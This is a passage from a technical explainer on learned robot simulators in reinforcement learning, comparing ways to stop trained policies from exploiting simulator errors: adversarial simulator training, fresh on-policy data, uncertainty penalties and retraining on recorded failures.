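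It is not clear why the released simulator worked better. The ETH researchers report training on 6 million transitions, compared with 7,991 for Singh's three copies, but the release does not record which data produced the published model. The released simulator missed all eight falls of its own policy, so better fall prediction alone does not explain the result. Unlike the copies, it also subtracts reward where its predictions are uncertain. But when Singh used the small recording to build a version with this penalty, one policy stood still and another fell in every episode.

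Singh next generated 6 million transitions in MuJoCo, including many from policies that fell, and trained new simulators on them. The table compares the simulators' errors on new MuJoCo data. The last column shows how often the ETH policy, which walks well in MuJoCo, fell when Singh ran it in each simulator.

| Simulator | Error after 1 step | After 100 steps | After 368 steps | Imagined falls of the ETH policy |
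|---|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 0.122 | 0.354 | 0.718 | 0% |
| New | 0.101 | 0.393 | 5.878 | 23% |
| New, trained twice as long | 0.087 | 0.280 | 1.616 | 39% |

The simulator in the last row predicted the MuJoCo robot better than the released one for at least two seconds, yet a good walker kept falling in it. A simulator can therefore have a low prediction error and still be unusable. Singh had scaled the 45 numbers badly and trained the new simulators on only a fraction of the data, so the experiment doesn't rule out that more data could help.

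Running a trusted policy inside the simulator was a better test than measuring prediction error. Singh compared the released simulator with 18 copies that had been trained somewhat further. How well the trusted ETH policy followed its speed commands inside each simulator correlated at about 0.8 with how well newly trained policies walked, while prediction error eight steps ahead ranked the simulators partly in reverse order. However, the planned main comparisons were inconclusive, and the test may measure only how much each copy differed from the original. The test also requires a policy that already works, which a team with a new robot may not have.

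Singh worked alone, with one gait and no real robot, and had to fit the MuJoCo model to the released recording. Two later policies from the released simulator fell in 37% of episodes. That is much lower than 80 falls in 80 episodes, but even this successful case still needed a lot of work.

### Training a simulator against its worst policy

If average accuracy is the wrong goal, developers need another one. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, propose a game between two players. The policy player looks for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most, and the model player changes the simulator to reduce that misjudgement. Written as a formula, the goal is

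min over M̂ of max over π of |V_π(M) − V_π(M̂)|,

where M is the real system, M̂ is the simulator and V_π is the return that policy π can expect. Singh's failed policies, with their high imagined returns, are the kind that the policy player would look for.

Training is safe from exploits if this maximum is small. Suppose the simulator's estimate of each policy's value is off by at most ε. It may overrate the policy that looks best in simulation by up to ε and underrate the truly best policy by up to ε, so an agent that picks the first policy loses at most 2ε.

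Searching through all policies would take too much computation, so the practical method uses a third network, called a critic. The critic learns to tell real next states from predicted ones, and the simulator learns to make them indistinguishable. Dann and colleagues prove that the largest misjudgement is then at most

γLκ(ε₁ + ε₂).

Here γ is the discount from Section 1, ε₁ is the average error the critic still detects in the data, and ε₂ allows for errors it cannot detect. L bounds how much a small change in the state can change the expected return. κ bounds how many times more often a situation occurs under any relevant policy than in the data. If falls make up 20% of a policy's steps but only 0.1% of the data, κ is at least 200.

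If the data contain no falls at all, as in the ANYmal recording, no finite κ exists and the guarantee is empty. L may also be enormous, because when a robot is close to falling, a tiny difference in tilt can decide whether it earns any further reward.

To improve coverage, the method uses an agent to search for errors. The agent acts in the real system, and its reward at each step is the simulator's prediction error. The method then uses the agent's experience as new training data to improve the simulator, and repeats the search. The researchers prove that the largest misjudgement is at most γL times the largest total prediction error any such agent could accumulate.

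The reverse need not hold, because prediction errors can cancel out or concern things that have no effect on the reward. The paper gives the example of a television showing static in the background. The static doesn't affect the original goal, since it doesn't change the value of any policy. But the critic compares next states without regard to reward, so if the simulator cannot reproduce the static, the agent may keep going back to the television.

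The researchers also prove that the repeated game settles down on average if both players learn well enough. The proof requires the error to be a convex function of the simulator, shaped roughly like a bowl with a single lowest level. The error is convex in the simulator's predictions but generally not in a neural network's weights.

In the first main experiment, the researchers trained simulators of five simulated machines on data that contained too few difficult situations, such as ground contacts and joints hitting their limits. Their method reduced the error in those situations by a factor of 1.55 to 2.20. For the pendulum, this error fell from 0.178 to 0.081, but average error rose from 0.055 to 0.076. The comparison favours the new method because, unlike the ordinary simulators, it could collect additional data.

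In a second experiment, the researchers gave each method a million steps in the real system, which was itself a simulator. The ordinary method collected its data with an agent that sought high reward. The researchers then trained fresh policies entirely inside the finished simulators. Policies from the new method came close to the best possible score on all four tasks, while policies from the ordinary method failed on three. This is better evidence that the new method prevents exploitation, although the methods differed in both data collection and training, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of the two.

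The method would be hard to use on a physical robot. At ANYmal's 50 commands per second, a million steps take over five and a half hours, and the robot would spend much of that time doing whatever the simulator predicts least accurately, which for a walking robot probably means falling.

### Collecting data where the policy goes

A gentler approach is to run the current policy on the real system from time to time and add the recordings to the training data. Jiang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) did this in *WoVR* for robot arms that follow written instructions. They trained a video model on recordings of the arm and improved the policy with GRPO inside the model. They then recorded the improved policy, used the recordings to update the model, and continued training. In most experiments, the conventional simulator LIBERO stood in for the real world.

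Their comparison separates the value of fresh data from the value of more data:

| Recordings used to train the world model | Success of the final policy |
|---|---|
| 1,500 from the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 from the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 from the original policy and 1,000 from the improved one | 82.5% |

The original policy succeeded in 50.0% of attempts. Before the update, the success rate in the world model could keep rising while the success rate in LIBERO lagged behind. The update narrowed this gap. On a real Franka arm, training in the world model raised the average success rate on three tasks from 51% to 80%.

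Jiang and colleagues also reduced how far ahead the model has to predict by starting some imagined rollouts from recorded moments just before the original policy usually failed. Fewer errors had then built up by the time the outcome was decided. Without this change, success fell from 82.5% to 79.7%. According to *Physical AI*, an earlier method, MBPO, similarly used short rollouts that branch off from real states. However, a short rollout may end before an action's later consequences appear.

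This remedy needs repeated access to the real system, with someone to reset it and record the outcomes. The new recordings also come late, because the policy has to train in the faulty model before anyone can record where it goes. A legged robot might crash during the first recording. After the update, the policy changes again and can move into another region that the data do not cover.

### Penalising uncertainty

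When developers have only a fixed set of recordings, they can instead discourage the policy from leaving them. *MOPO* (2020) introduced a method that replaces the reward r with

r − λu,

where u estimates how uncertain the model is about the next state and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Its guarantee is that the learned policy will be about as good as the best policy that stays where uncertainty is low. *MOReL* (2020) describes a stricter method. As *A Survey on Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) explains, it trains several models, and if their predictions differ by more than a threshold, the rollout enters a final state with a negative reward.

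*Offline Robotic World Model* (Li, Krause and Hutter, 2025) applied the penalty to the ANYmal D robot. Its simulator makes five predictions of each next state and uses the disagreement between them as u. With λ at 0.5 or less, policies earned high imagined rewards by exploiting the model and then failed in the test, where some robots could not walk at all. With λ at 2.0 or more, the policies became too cautious. A well-chosen value in between produced a policy that worked on the real robot.

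Training requires no new real data, but choosing λ requires tests outside the model, as choosing the temperature did in Doom. A value that works in one simulator may fail in another. Suppose walking earns 1 point per step and λ is 1. If the disagreement is 0.46, each step earns 0.54 points. If the disagreement is 1.5, each step loses half a point, so the best policy is to end the episode immediately. This happened in one of Singh's simulators, where imagined episodes shrank from 228 steps to 1 during training.

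Singh also measured how well the disagreement reflects the true error. In the released simulator, it ranked errors very well, with a correlation of 0.90 after 100 steps, but it was far too small. To cover 68% of the errors, as a correct estimate would, it had to be multiplied by 6.6 after one step and by 31 after 100 steps, so no single λ can correct both. One reason the disagreement is too small is that the five predictions come from networks that share most of their parameters, so they often make the same mistake.

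*HaWMPO* (2026) replaces the disagreement with a separate network that scores how unreliable an imagined rollout is, and GRPO then gives unreliable rollouts less weight. This improved results on LIBERO. But the network learns from hand-picked warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, so it may miss other kinds of error.

A penalty can also keep an agent from finding a better option. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (Ni, Derman and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice between two slot machines. The recordings cover only one, which pays out half the time. With a large enough penalty, the agent never tries the other machine, even if it always pays out. The paper's agent instead trains across several models that fit the recordings but make different predictions about the unknown machine, and it learns to try that machine briefly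 before deciding which one to play.

The full method still measures uncertainty, but uses it to cut a rollout short when the predictions become unreliable. Across 33 sets of recordings it did about as well as the leading cautious methods, and on realistic tasks it did best where the recorded behaviour was poor. Trying an unknown option carries little risk with a slot machine, but one bad attempt can break a walking robot, so a penalty may be the better choice for robots even if it reduces performance somewhat.

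### Retraining on failures

Singh's recording lacked falls, and recordings of robot arms often lack failures too, because researchers collect them to show a robot how to succeed. Liu, Bai and colleagues (*World-VLA-Loop*, 2026) found that video models trained on such data often show a successful grasp when the real gripper would narrowly miss. They therefore made sure to collect near misses, recording roughly 50 successes and 50 failures for each new task, and trained the model to predict success or failure along with the images. After each round of policy training, they recorded the new policy's successes and near misses and trained the model on those too.

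After two rounds, success on a real arm rose by 36.7 percentage points on one task and 26.6 on another. The model's predictions of success or failure matched the real outcome in 87% of test cases on average, but in only 78% for pushing a cube. If the errors follow a pattern, such as counting a cube that stops just short of its target as a success, further training will reinforce the behaviour that produces them.

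Each new task needs few recordings, but the researchers had first trained the model on about 35,000 recordings from a conventional simulator. Someone also has to produce and label the failures, which is easy with a cup and a gripper but much harder when an expensive legged robot has to fall. The method also covers only the kinds of failure that have already happened.

Retraining can also damage a simulator that worked. The 18 copies in Singh's comparison were made by training the released simulator a little further on MuJoCo data. All 18 predicted the MuJoCo robot more accurately than the original did, both one step and eight steps ahead, but policies trained in 13 of them could not walk. At the original learning rate, 20 training steps were enough to cause this. A developer who checked the prediction error only at one and eight steps would have accepted all 18 copies, although only 2 had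 a lower error than the original 100 steps ahead. Each retrained simulator therefore needs a check of its predictions over a longer range and a new test with policies trained inside it.
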